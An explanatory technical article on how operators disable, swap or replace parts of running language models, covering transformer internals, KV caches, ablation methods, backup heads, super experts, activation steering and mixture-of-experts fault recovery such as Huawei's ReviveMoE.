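# Disabling and Replacing Parts of a Neural Network While It Is Running

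## What a running language model consists of

A neural network consists of a large set of numbers, called weights, and a fixed sequence of arithmetic operations that uses them to turn an input into an output. Training sets the weights. An operator then loads them onto accelerator chips, and the network begins to process requests. The operator can still switch off part of the network, swap a small add-on module, or load different weights altogether while requests keep arriving. An operator might do this because a chip has failed and the weights on it are lost, because a newer version is ready, or because the developer wants to remove an ability the model should not have.

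A component is any part of a network that an operator can address separately, from a single weight to a whole layer. Most of the evidence on changing components while a network is running comes from transformers, the design behind most large language models.

### From text to the next token

Suppose that a user sends the words "The capital of France is". The server cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each one: a list of numbers, hundreds long in small models and up to tens of thousands long in large ones. These vectors pass through a stack of layers, 96 of them in OpenAI's GPT-3. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described the stack in terms that researchers still use. Every token position carries a running total, the residual stream, which begins as the token's own vector. Each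 layer computes something from the total and adds the result to it. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the rule for layer ℓ, where h stands for the residual stream at one position:

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention output(ℓ) + feed-forward output(ℓ)

Attention moves information between tokens. An attention layer contains many heads that work in parallel. Each head multiplies the stream at each position by three weight matrices to get a query, a key and a value. It then takes the dot product of the current token's query with its own key and the key of every earlier token. A function called softmax turns these scores into positive shares that add up to one, and the head adds up the values, weighted by those shares. A last matrix converts the sum into a vector of the stream's size, which the head adds to the current token's stream. A head can thus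 carry information from "France" to the position of "is".

The feed-forward block that follows processes each token separately, as *FailSafe* (2025), a paper on keeping models in service, also describes. The block expands each token's vector into a longer list of intermediate numbers, called neurons, and then shrinks it back. There are typically four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the stream into one score for every token in the vocabulary. Softmax converts the scores into probabilities, and the server uses them to draw the next token, in this case probably "Paris".

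Because a head's output is one term in a sum, an operator can remove it and the model can still run. The next layer receives a vector of the same size, without that head's contribution. The other heads in the same layer are unaffected because heads within a layer do not depend on one another, but later layers compute from the altered total. Elhage and colleagues also saw hints that some heads and neurons erase what earlier layers wrote by adding its negative. Removing such a component would leave information in the stream that the model normally deletes.

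In real models, removing one term also changes the scale of the rest, because the stream is rescaled before each layer according to its overall size. Elhage and colleagues left out this rescaling, and they studied small models with at most two layers and no feed-forward blocks. Some recent models also do more than add layer outputs together. In Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, each layer draws selectively on earlier layers through a mechanism called Attention Residuals. *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works* contrasts this with the usual practice of summing them all equally. In such a model, dropping one layer's output can also change how much weight later layers give to the others.

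### Mixture-of-experts layers

Many of the largest models replace the single feed-forward block of a layer with a set of smaller ones, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) defines the layer's output y for a token vector h as

y = Σ g(i) × E(i), summed over the k experts with the highest router scores

Here E(i) is the output of expert i for that token, and g(i) is its router score after softmax. The router selects experts separately for each token in each mixture-of-experts layer. According to its model card, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 has 896 experts and selects 16 of them per token, alongside 2 shared experts. It has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses 104 billion of them for each token.

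For a given token, 880 of the 896 experts contribute nothing. A mixture-of-experts model already runs with most of its experts idle, and an operator can disable an expert by masking its score so that the router does not select it.

### Prefill, decoding and the KV cache

Generation has two phases. In prefill, the server runs all the prompt's tokens through the model in parallel and produces the first new token. In decoding, it produces the remaining tokens one at a time, running only the newest token through the model at each step. The KV cache makes this possible. During prefill, every attention layer stores the keys and values it computes in this cache. *An Approximate Queueing Model of LLM Inference Serving for SLO-Driven Autoscaling* (2026) describes how, at each decoding step, the server adds the new token's keys and values and attention reads the entire cache. Without the cache, the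 server would have to process the whole text again for every token.

Caching keys and values works because a token attends only to earlier tokens, so later tokens cannot change its keys and values. The weights must also stay the same. Keys and values are computed using particular weight matrices, so a cache computed with different weights from those now in use is stale.

The cache is large. Li, Wang and Chen (2026), in *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy*, a survey of how servers manage it, give the size per token as

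2 × layers × KV heads × head dimension × bytes per number

A model like Llama 3.1 70B has 80 layers, 8 KV heads, a head dimension of 128 and 2 bytes per number, so its key-value cache takes 2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes for each token. The first 2 accounts for storing both keys and values. A conversation of 32,000 tokens takes about 10.5 GB, and a hundred such conversations take more than a terabyte. There would be more KV heads if each query head had its own keys and values. In models of this class, groups of query heads share them, so switching off a single query head frees no cache memory.

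The formula does not fit every new design. In Kimi K3, 69 of the 93 layers use a form of attention whose memory stays the same size regardless of the text's length. The other 24 use a variant of multi-head latent attention, which stores its cache differently.

### One copy of the weights, many users

A server usually works on several requests at once. Gordic's *Inside vLLM* describes this process in vLLM, a widely used open-source serving program. Each new request joins a waiting queue. The server then repeats a cycle in which a scheduler selects a group of requests, called a batch, and the model processes their tokens together in one forward pass. After each pass, the server adds a new token to each request in the decoding phase and releases the requests that have finished. Masks inside the attention computation restrict each request to its own tokens, so one user's text does not leak into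 another's answer.

Modern servers use continuous batching, in which finished requests leave the batch and waiting ones join it after any step. A busy server therefore always has requests in flight (still being answered), so an operator never gets a natural pause in which to change the model without affecting someone's answer. The closest thing to a pause is the boundary between two steps.

Users share the weights because reading them from memory takes time. During decoding, the chips have to read every weight that the step uses, and Bharadwaj, Mallick and colleagues (2026) point out in *GAUSS*, a Microsoft report on predicting server performance, that doing this for one request at a time wastes the accelerator. As a rough example, a dense model of 70 billion parameters at 2 bytes each takes up 140 GB and could run on eight chips that each hold 80 GB and read 3 TB per second, for a total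 of 24 TB per second. (Current chips read between 1 and 5 TB per second, according to the survey by Li and colleagues.) To serve a single request of 32,000 tokens, the chips have to read the weights and the request's cache, about 150 GB, for every new token, which takes about 6 milliseconds. With 40 such requests in the batch, they read the weights once for all of them, plus 420 GB of caches. The step takes about 23 milliseconds and yields 40 tokens, so the same hardware produces roughly ten times as much text in the same time.

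Forty private copies of the weights would also take up 5.6 TB, and the eight chips have only 640 GB. Even with a single copy, the remaining 500 GB holds at most 47 caches of this size. Bharadwaj and colleagues observe that memory limits how many requests can share a machine more than arithmetic does.

All requests in a batch share the same weights, so overwriting a weight affects every one of them from the next step onwards. A change meant for one user has to be made to the numbers computed for that user's tokens.

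When one set of chips cannot handle all the requests, the operator runs replicas, which are additional complete copies of the model, each with its own queue and cache memory. A dispatcher spreads requests among them based on periodic snapshots of how busy each replica is. *Simulate Before You Scale* (2026) warns that these snapshots may be out of date by the time the dispatcher acts on them. The operator can change one replica while the others keep running.

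A mixture-of-experts model can run with many copies of some parts and only one copy of others. A rank is one of the processes that together run a model, usually one per chip. *ReviveMoE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how Huawei's cloud service copies the attention weights onto many ranks but divides the experts among them. Each attention rank handles its own requests and keeps its own cache, but all of them send tokens to the ranks that hold the experts the router picks. Altering an attention head on one rank therefore affects only the requests there, whereas losing the only copy of an expert can affect requests on every rank.

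### What stays fixed and what changes

In ordinary service, the server loads the weights once at start-up, and they do not change between requests. Huawei's recovery system relies on this, so it does not need the periodic backups that training requires.

Captured graphs also stay fixed. One pass through a model consists of many small chip operations, and launching each one separately takes time, so the server records the sequence once and replays it. On Nvidia hardware, the recording is called a CUDA graph. LMSYS's *Advanced CUDA Graph Techniques in SGLang* (2026), on another open-source serving program, describes the drawbacks. A graph works only for the batch shape it was recorded for, so the server records several and pads smaller batches to fit. For GLM-5.2, a large mixture-of-experts model, 42 recorded prefill shapes occupy 2.4 GB of memory for as long as the server runs. The documentation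 of PyTorch, a standard software library for neural networks, specifies that the memory addresses must also stay the same between replays. If an operator puts new weights at a new address, the graph keeps reading from the old one.

Other parts of the server's state change constantly. Requests enter and leave the queues at every step. The KV cache grows with each token, and the server allocates and frees its memory in small blocks (16 tokens each by default in vLLM). A block can remain in memory after the request that created it ends. If a later prompt begins with the same text, the server reuses the stored keys and values and skips that part of prefill. This reuse is common when an operator places the same long instructions before every conversation. A request can therefore use cached state from another user's request that ended long before.

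Routing tables also change, though less often. A routing table records which chip holds which expert, and the server can rewrite it to even out the load. It is separate from the router, which is part of the weights and scores experts. The vLLM documentation gives the example of DeepSeek-R1, which has 256 experts in each mixture-of-experts layer. Adding 32 duplicates brings the total to 288, or nine on each of 32 ranks.

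The parts of a running model that are normally fixed can still be changed. *Elastic Expert Parallelism in vLLM* (Alroy, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists what becomes invalid when an operator adds ranks to a live mixture-of-experts deployment: the communication groups that link the ranks, the assignment of experts, the placement of weights and the captured graphs. A single command starts the operation, but the server has to update these parts in a set order. It first prepares new communication groups and copies all weights except the experts' to the new ranks. It then switches to the new layout and records its graphs again before reassigning the experts and moving their weights.

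### Three kinds of change and three scopes

An operator can disable a component, swap a module or replace weights. Disabling a component stops its output from contributing, as when Huawei's system masks the experts lost with a failed chip. Swapping exchanges an adapter, a small set of trained weights added to the base model, and leaves the base model unchanged. The most common form of adapter is LoRA, which stores each adjustment as a pair of small matrices. A company might exchange an adapter trained on legal documents for one trained on medical notes. Replacing overwrites the model's own weights. Li and colleagues at Huawei describe a case confined to one chip, where the system discards a spare copy of the attention weights and loads the lost experts from disk in its place.

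Changes differ in scope as well as kind, and can apply to one request, one server or the whole service. vLLM lets requests use different adapters. Its guide *Automatic Prefix Caching* explains that vLLM includes the adapter's identity in the label of each cache block, which keeps the stored keys and values for different adapters apart. On a single server, an operator can mask an expert in one replica while the other replicas go on using it. A company can also change the whole service by moving every replica to a new version of the model. Replicas seldom finish loading at the same instant, so for a time two users who send the same question may get answers from different weights.

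## Choosing a component and predicting what its removal will do

To remove an ability from a running model, an operator first has to find the components that produce it. The weights contain no labels for these components, so the operator has to identify them by taking measurements. The operator can use the same measurements to predict what else removing the components will change.

### Linking a component to a function

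The measurement that takes the least compute is how often, or how strongly, each component responds to a certain kind of text. In a mixture-of-experts model, the router's choices show how often each expert is used. Aleksandrov, Bashirov and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism*, recorded these choices while two models labelled online comments. The less-used half of each layer's experts handled only 2 to 13 per cent of the routing. These counts don't measure how much the output depends on the few tokens that a rarely used expert does process, so such an expert may not be safe to remove.

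Attribution estimates how much each component contributes to a particular output. Because the residual stream is a sum, one can take the vector that a head adds at the last position and compute how much it raises the score of "Paris" relative to that of "Rome". This direct attribution omits the head's effects through later layers. Activation patching includes them. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, describe the procedure. One runs the model on a clean prompt and on a corrupted one that calls for a different answer, copies one component's activation from the corrupted run into the clean run, and measures how the output changes. Patching requires a separate forward pass for every component. Faster methods estimate the effects of all components together by multiplying the difference between each component's two activations by a gradient, the rate at which the answer's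 score changes with that activation.

The choice of components depends heavily on the method used to score them. Li and Subramani applied two of the fast methods to six tasks in five models and took the highest-scoring components as each task's circuit, the set of components responsible for it. For the same task, the two methods' circuits shared on average only 23 per cent of the components that appeared in either. One of the methods found circuits for two different tasks that shared 56 per cent.

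Li and Subramani then ablated the circuits. With one method, removing the heads and feed-forward blocks in a task's circuit lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing those in another task's circuit. With the other method, the difference was 5.4 points. An operator who removed such a set to disable arithmetic would probably damage other abilities about as much. Circuits made of individual neurons were far more specific, but the neurons changed from one example to the next. Typically, only about 4 per cent of the neurons in one example's circuit also appeared in at least half of the other examples' circuits.

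### What to put in the component's place

Ablation tests a candidate by removing its contribution. Later layers still need a vector of the usual size, so the operator has to choose a replacement. If a(x) is the component's output for an input x, the usual choices are

zero ablation: replace a(x) with 0

mean ablation: replace a(x) with the average of a over a set of reference texts

resample ablation: replace a(x) with a(x′), the output for some other text x′

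Suppose a neuron's value always lies between 8 and 12, with an average of 10. Replacing it with 10 shifts it by at most 2, while replacing it with 0 shifts it by at least 8, to a value the network never produces. *Circuit Breaking* (2023) warns that such an unusual zero can itself act as a strong signal to the components that read it. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) calls resampling probably the most principled choice because resampled values have all occurred naturally.

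Mean and resample ablation also remove less than zero ablation. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) points out that they delete only information that varies across the reference texts. If all those texts are in English, mean ablation preserves a component's constant contribution to writing in English.

Zero ablation sometimes does less damage than mean ablation. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) found that it did significantly less in image networks trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. Zero is an ordinary value in a network whose units are often inactive. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) adds another option, replacing the component with a constant found by optimisation. On a live server, zero ablation needs no extra data, while mean ablation needs one stored vector per component. Resampling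 would make a user's answer depend on a randomly drawn text, so it is better suited to offline tests.

Any replacement disturbs the residual stream, and some places in a network are fragile to any disturbance of a given size, whatever its content. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (Kousar and Zia, 2026) tests for this in an image classifier. It compares each mean ablation with a control that adds the same change to the stream but shuffles its values among the dimensions, which preserves the change's size and removes its content. Averaged over the blocks of the smallest model, the real ablations and the controls differed by less than 0.05 percentage points of accuracy. In DeiT-Small, a classifier built only on attention, some real ablations reduced accuracy by up to 4.2 points more than their controls, so the method can detect an effect of content where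 there is one.

Removing a single MambaVision block did little damage, 0.11 to 0.34 points on average depending on the model's size. Removing all blocks of one type did 3.7 to 8.4 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects, so testing blocks one at a time missed most of their combined effect.

### Backup heads in GPT-2 small

Language models show the same kind of joint dependence. GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 144 attention heads, completes "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) traces this behavior to specific heads. Some heads detect that "John" has occurred twice, and others use this to turn attention away from "John". Name mover heads then attend to the remaining name and raise its score, while negative name movers lower it. Backup name movers normally contribute little, but take over when a researcher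 disables the main name movers.

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured how backup heads take over when the main name movers are ablated. In the intact model, the margin, which is the correct name's score minus the other name's score before softmax, averaged 2.57. Ablating the three main name movers lowered it by only 0.28, to 2.29, while the direct contribution of eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When the researchers held those eight heads at their original outputs so that they could not respond, the margin fell by a further 0.57. Ablating the main and backup heads together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

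An operator who ablated only the three main heads would find the ability almost intact. The measured drop in performance would also be a poor guide to how much the model relies on those heads, because that drop depends on eight other heads that the operator might later remove for an unrelated reason.

### Searching for backups before a change

Conditional co-ablation, the method that Gong and colleagues propose, ablates every candidate head twice: once in the intact model and once with the main heads already gone. Let z₀ be the intact model's scores for all tokens in the vocabulary, S the set of heads that the operator plans to remove, and u a candidate backup. The candidate's effects in the two conditions are

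d(u) = z₀ − z(without u)

d(u | S) = z(without S) − z(without S and u)

and its conditional co-ablation score is

score(u) = size of d(u | S) − size of d(u)

The size of a change is its variance across the vocabulary, averaged over prompts and positions, with each token weighted by its probability in the intact model. Variance is suitable because adding the same number to every token's logit changes neither the variance nor the probabilities. A dormant backup gets a high score because its effect is small while S is present and large after S is removed, while a head that matters equally in both conditions gets zero.

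Gong and colleagues prove with a small example that measurements of individual heads in the intact model cannot always find such a backup. Let q be a signal from the main heads, equal to 1 while they work and 0 once they are gone. Let b be the activity of a backup, which is 1 unless an operator ablates it. Suppose that together they contribute to the output

[q + (1 − q) × b] × w

where w is the change in token scores that produces the right answer. With q = 1, the bracket equals 1 whatever the value of b. Ablating the backup changes nothing, and the gradient with respect to b, (1 − q) × w, is also zero. A head with no connection to the output gives exactly the same readings. With q = 0, the contribution becomes b × w, and the backup supplies all of it.

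To test the method, Gong and colleagues ranked the 141 remaining heads of GPT-2 small and checked whether the eight known backups ranked highest. They report the ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head, which is 0.5 by chance. Conditional co-ablation scored 0.941, and the best attribution method that used only the intact model scored 0.665. When they instead removed sets of three other heads whose removal did similar damage, the score fell to about 0.40, so the search works only if the operator starts from the right set.

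The search is fast enough to run before a change. For Llama 3.1 8B, which has 1,024 heads, both scans took six minutes on one GPU with 48 prompts. The evidence is weaker outside this circuit. The ranking agreed with measured repair in eleven of twelve further tests on four kinds of head, but the average agreement was only 0.12 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

### The dispute over self-repair

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) propose in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that the rise in the backup heads' contribution may not be a response to damage, although it looks like one. If a component always pushes against an answer in proportion to how strongly an earlier component supports it, removing the earlier component also removes the opposing push. The output then falls by less than expected, even though no component has taken on a new role.

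They looked for such counterweights in four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using statements that the models had to judge true or false. In each model, one or two neurons, which they call the core, carried slightly more than half of the verdict. They set the core to a series of values and expressed each as a dose λ. A dose of +1 is the core's normal value for the statement, −1 is its value for the matching statement with the opposite truth value, and 0 is the midpoint. They then measured how much each later unit contributed to the verdict at each dose. If a unit is a backup that switches on, its contribution should stay flat until the core's signal has largely gone, and then rise. If the unit is coupled to the core all the time, the contribution should follow a straight line:

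contribution(λ) = own + γ × λ

A negative slope γ marks a counterweight. The constant, own, is what the unit contributes when the core carries no signal in either direction.

Of 81 later units, 68 had a contribution whose slope against dose was reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted at doses of +1, 0 and −1 predicted the contributions at +½ and −½ with a median error of 9 per cent of each unit's range. In GPT-2 small, the test could be applied to ten name-completion heads. The contributions of seven changed linearly with dose, and all seven were counterweights. In the four larger models, rescaling of the residual stream explained at most 4.5 per cent of the effect that Ahmad and colleagues checked. Earlier work had attributed part of self-repair to this rescaling.

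The dose scale also shows that zero ablation can strengthen a signal instead of removing it. Suppose a core neuron has the value 10 for a true statement and 6 for its false partner. The midpoint is 8, and each dose unit is a step of 2. Setting the neuron to zero gives the true statement a dose of −4, which makes the signal for "false" four times as strong as normal. It gives the false statement a dose of +4, which reinforces the correct verdict, so both cases are pushed towards "false".

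The evidence does not rule out backups. The straight lines come mainly from one task, measured at one token, and from units that the researchers picked because their weights promote or suppress words such as "true" and "false". The held-out doses lie between the fitted ones, so other smooth curves could also fit. The two teams also measure different quantities. Gong and colleagues report what the backup heads add directly to the answer's score, which is positive even in the intact model. Ahmad and colleagues measure a unit's total effect, including its influence on later layers. A head can raise the answer's score directly but lower it overall through that influence.

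Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, split the compensation into parts, using the same name-completion task:

loss at the output = direct contribution removed − suppression released − response of other components − effect of rescaling

Released suppression occurs when heads that normally lower the correct name's score lower it less after an ablation. When the researchers ablated ten heads in GPT-2 XL, the model recovered 0.97 points of the margin. Released suppression accounted for 0.32 of these points, and the response of other components accounted for 0.51. The 0.51 is a net change across all the remaining components, so it may include released suppression from heads that nobody has identified.

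Gupta and colleagues also found that compensation shrinks as models grow. In Pythia-410M, removing heads that contributed 0.5 points to the margin left it slightly higher than before. In Pythia-12B, a model from the same family with about 30 times as many parameters, removing heads with the same contribution lowered the margin by 0.38. The larger model had much less standing suppression to release, so tests on the smaller model can't predict how well the larger one will tolerate a change.

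The dispute matters to an operator who wants to remove an ability completely. If the compensating heads are backups, ablating them along with the main heads removes the ability. If they are counterweights, ablating them while part of the main circuit remains may strengthen the behaviour.

### When a tiny part holds up the whole model

Redundancy can make the removal of a component look harmless, but removing even a single weight can ruin a model's predictions. Earlier researchers found such weights and named them super weights. In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) set the published super weights of five models to zero. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts text, rose by orders of magnitude in all five, going from 9.59 to 42,024 in OLMo-7B. That model's accuracy on a multiple-choice science test fell only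 from 73.3 to 60.5 per cent, because choosing among four fixed answers is easier than writing coherent text.

Subramanian and colleagues then looked for super weights in five other models by removing the largest weights, which had no measurable effect. They conclude that the collapse is not universal. The result could also mean that size is the wrong criterion, since super weights were originally found by tracing unusually large activations back to the weights that cause them. In a search of that kind in OLMo-1B, the same nine weights produced the largest spikes for all 1,000 texts.

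In some mixture-of-experts models, a few experts matter far more than the rest. Su, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, removed 3 of the 6,144 experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B, and the model began to produce repetitive, uninformative text. When they removed 10 of the 15,677 experts in DeepSeek-R1, its average score on five hard tests in science, mathematics and programming fell from 75.64 to 1.81, while perplexity rose only from 3.33 to 5.18. An operator who checked only perplexity would have underestimated the damage. Removing randomly chosen experts instead left the scores almost unchanged.

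The damage spreads through attention. When other tokens contain nothing useful to a head, many heads direct most of their attention to the first few tokens, called attention sinks, which carry little content. The sinks depend on a few enormous values that the super experts write into the residual stream in the early layers. Removing the super experts eliminates these values, so the sinks collapse and attention shifts to the wrong tokens throughout the rest of the model.

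Super experts are easy to remove by accident. Aleksandrov and colleagues found that Qwen's router sends its three super experts at most about an average share of tokens, so a mask that drops the least-used experts can remove all three. Whenever this happened, the model gave no readable answers. In one such case, a mask of the same size that kept the three experts restored the score to 0.803, compared with 0.816 for the full model. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b was affected much less. Its attention heads have a built-in way to attend to nothing, and removing its two super experts lowered the score by at most about 0.06.

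Input placed before a request can also change what the model depends on. Aleksandrov and colleagues adapted Qwen by placing learned vectors before the user's text. After they removed its super experts, the model still gave readable answers with 100 vectors, though its score fell by about half, but it did not give readable answers with 200 or 500. Test results from the plain model therefore may not hold for a customer's adapted version.

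### Subtracting a direction instead

Activation steering leaves all components in place and alters what passes between them. At a chosen layer, the server changes the residual stream h to

h′ = h − α × v

where v is a direction associated with some behaviour and α sets the strength. To find a direction for refusal, for example, researchers average the activations for harmful requests and for harmless ones, and take the difference. Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, added such a vector in Llama 3 8B Instruct. Doing so at a single token was enough to make the model refuse a harmless request.

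Steering works well as a runtime switch. Setting α to zero ends the intervention, no weights need to be restored, and the server can steer one request in a batch without affecting the others. If steering is turned off partway through an answer, some of the effect persists, because the model still uses the text written so far and the keys and values that later layers computed from steered activations.

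Steering strength is hard to choose. Finlayson and colleagues found that natural activations sit in separate regions, which they call basins, and that later layers tend to move disturbed activations back towards basins. A weak push may therefore fade, while a strong one can make the text incoherent. When they set the strength separately for each activation, so that the activation landed in the intended basin, steering from English to Chinese left 19 per cent fewer non-Chinese tokens than a fixed strength did.

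A model can also correct its output while it is still being steered. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models to explain everyday and technical subjects while adding a direction for an unrelated concept to their activations at every token. When Llama-3.3-70B was asked about probability and steered towards body positions, it first wrote about standing and sitting, then wrote that it had made a mistake and gave a largely correct explanation. It explicitly restarted in 7.4 per cent of its steered answers and improved in 3.8 per cent. The four smaller models did so in fewer than 1 per cent. There were no restarts in 7,892 answers without steering.

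McKenzie and colleagues tested whether the model was reacting to the steering or to its own off-topic text. They gave the off-topic openings to an unsteered copy, which corrected itself more often than the steered model did, in 7 to 13.5 per cent of cases. The visible text is therefore enough to trigger a restart, but it does not fully explain why the rest of the answer stays on topic. Under steering, continuations scored 8.7 out of 100 with no prior text, 30.4 after an on-topic passage of matching length, and 54.5 after the model's own correction.

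An instruction to stop and return to the subject raised the rate of successful recovery from 3.8 to 14.8 per cent, so a user's prompt might weaken an operator's steering. But these experiments only added irrelevant concepts, and it is still unknown whether models recover when an operator subtracts a direction to suppress a dangerous ability. The counts also exclude any recovery that happens without an explicit restart.

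### What a prediction can promise

An operator can predict the effect most reliably by making the exact change, with the same components and replacement values, on a spare replica that has the same adapters and standing instructions as the model in service. The operator then measures the combined effect directly instead of adding up separate ones. Searching for every dangerous combination is not feasible. Llama 3.1 8B has 178 million possible sets of three heads, and testing them all would take one GPU about a year at the speed Gong and colleagues report.

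Such a trial supports conclusions about the prompts it used and others like them, but it cannot rule out rare failures. If 200 independent test prompts all give good answers, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1.5 per cent at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. On a service that handles a million similar requests a day, that would mean up to 15,000 bad answers daily.

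## Switching off, losing and moving experts in a mixture-of-experts model

A mixture-of-experts model can lose an expert and keep running, because the router can pick the next-best one instead. Operators rely on this mainly after a chip fails, and most measurements come from such failures, but they can also use the same mechanism to switch an expert off on purpose.

### Masking an expert

How a mask works depends on how the model turns router scores into weights. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the formulas for DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters. Each of its mixture-of-experts layers has 256 routed experts, of which every token uses 8, and one shared expert that all tokens use. For a token vector u, the score of routed expert i is

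s(i) = sigmoid(u · e(i))

where e(i) is a vector learned in training, and the sigmoid function maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The layer selects the k experts with the highest scores and divides each score by the sum of the selected ones:

g(i) = s(i) / Σ s(j), summed over the k selected experts

The weights g(i) therefore always add up to one. Suppose that a layer has five experts and selects two:

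| Expert | Raw score | Score after sigmoid | Weight, no mask | Weight, A masked | Weight, B masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.20 | 0.9 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.75 |
| B | 0.41 | 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0 |
| C | −0.85 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| D | −1.39 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| E | −2.20 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

To mask B, the server sets B's score to minus infinity just before the layer selects the top two experts. The layer then selects A and C, divides their scores, 0.9 and 0.3, by their sum, 1.2, and its output changes from 0.60 × A + 0.40 × B to 0.75 × A + 0.25 × C. Masking B therefore also increases A's weight by a quarter.

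Setting B's raw score to zero would not switch it off, because the sigmoid of zero is 0.5, which is still higher than C's score. Masking B before the sigmoid could also fail. B's score would become 0, but DeepSeek-V3 adds a bias to each score when it selects experts, to even out their load, and a bias of 0.4 could still put B ahead of C. Because the bias is left out of the weights, B would then take one of the two places with a weight of zero, leaving A as the only selected expert that contributes to the output. Li and colleagues, who built Huawei's recovery system ReviveMoE, avoid this by applying the mask immediately before the selection.

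A mask switches off every copy of an expert at once, whichever chips hold them. The weights stay in memory, so removing the mask brings the expert back at the next step. The router does not choose shared experts, so it cannot substitute another expert for a shared one that is switched off.

### Why one failed chip stops the whole service

A large deployment splits the experts across dozens or hundreds of chips, and each chip needs results from the others in every mixture-of-experts layer. When one chip stops responding, the others soon stall waiting for it.

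Machine failures are routine in large deployments. *Making MoE-based LLM Inference Resilient with Tarragon* (Zhang, Tam and colleagues, 2026) uses a published figure of 99.5 per cent average uptime per machine. At that rate, a deployment of 40 machines with eight GPUs each has about an 18 per cent chance of having at least one machine down at any given moment.

The usual remedy is to restart the whole instance, which rebuilds much that the failure didn't damage. In *FastEEP*, Feng, He and colleagues (2026) timed the startup of one rank of DeepSeek-V2-Lite, a small model running on eight GPUs. It took 126 seconds. Loading the weights took only 10 seconds, while preparing and compiling the chip operations took 32 and recording the captured graphs took 36.

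### Huawei's three answers to a lost expert

ReviveMoE keeps the healthy processes running and repairs only what the failure broke. A monitor checks for missing heartbeats and fault reports from the chips' software. When it finds a failed chip, the system pauses all ranks.

If the failed chip was running attention, its KV caches are lost, but the prompts and the tokens generated so far are still in the host computer's memory. ReviveMoE joins each prompt and its generated tokens into one longer prompt and sends it to a healthy rank. That rank runs prefill on the longer prompt and continues the answer, so the user gets a delay instead of an error.

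The healthy ranks may have stopped in the middle of a step, after some layers stored keys and values for the newest token but before later layers did. Reusing such a cache could corrupt the answer. Each rank therefore logs every change to its block table, which records the memory blocks that belong to each request, and clears the log when a new step begins. After a failure, the rank undoes the logged changes, for example by releasing a block it has just allocated, and computes the token again. Databases cancel half-finished transactions the same way.

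Attention weights exist on many ranks, so losing one copy does no lasting harm. Li and colleagues offer three remedies for lost experts. If another chip holds a copy of every lost expert, the system deletes the failed copies from the routing table and keeps running the full model.

Operators already keep such redundant copies, but they choose which experts to copy to improve speed. DeepSeek duplicates its busiest experts and revises the choice about every ten minutes, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*. In its decoding layout, 320 GPUs each hold one expert per layer, and DeepSeek reserves 64 of them for duplicates and shared experts. At least 192 of the 256 routed experts in a layer therefore have only one copy, and a GPU failure is likely to remove one of these.

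When no copy of an expert is left, ReviveMoE can switch a chip from running attention to running experts, provided that the two run on separate chips. It moves the requests off the attention chip, discards its caches and attention weights, and loads the lost experts from disk. The remaining option is to mask the missing experts.

Li and colleagues simulated the failure of one chip in a DeepSeek V3 deployment on 80 Huawei Ascend chips. A restart took 83.1 seconds, even with a saved compilation and the software containers already running. ReviveMoE restored the service in as little as 10.2 seconds. Recovery took about the same time whether the failed chip ran attention, held experts with redundant copies, or held experts that ReviveMoE then masked. Updating the router took less than 50 milliseconds. Switching a chip's role took about 53 seconds, including 40.6 seconds spent mainly on loading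 weights.

Most of the remaining time went on the captured graph, which Huawei's software compiles for a fixed number of chips. Recompiling it from scratch took 12.9 minutes. Huawei runs the slowest stages of compilation in advance for a deployment with one fewer chip and saves the result to disk, which leaves 6 to 8 seconds of work after a failure. This helps only with failures for which the operator has prepared a graph.

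Li and colleagues also suggest combining the remedies. The service could mask the lost experts and resume within seconds, load their weights onto another chip in the background, and then return to using the full set of experts.

### What DeepSeek V3 loses with its experts

Li and colleagues measured how masking affects performance by masking growing shares of DeepSeek V3's experts and recording ten test scores. In one series they masked the experts that each test used most, as a bad case, and in the other they masked evenly spaced experts, such as every eighth one. The table gives the average of all ten scores, along with the scores on GSM8K (school-level mathematics problems) and MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects).

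| Share masked | Average, most-used | Average, evenly spaced | GSM8K, most-used | GSM8K, evenly spaced | MMLU, most-used | MMLU, evenly spaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.683 | 0.683 | 0.641 | 0.641 | 0.845 | 0.845 |
| 1/64 | 0.681 | 0.679 | 0.658 | 0.633 | 0.842 | 0.843 |
| 1/32 | 0.681 | 0.679 | 0.650 | 0.635 | 0.835 | 0.843 |
| 1/16 | 0.675 | 0.678 | 0.616 | 0.637 | 0.825 | 0.843 |
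| 1/8 | 0.663 | 0.668 | 0.540 | 0.589 | 0.803 | 0.823 |
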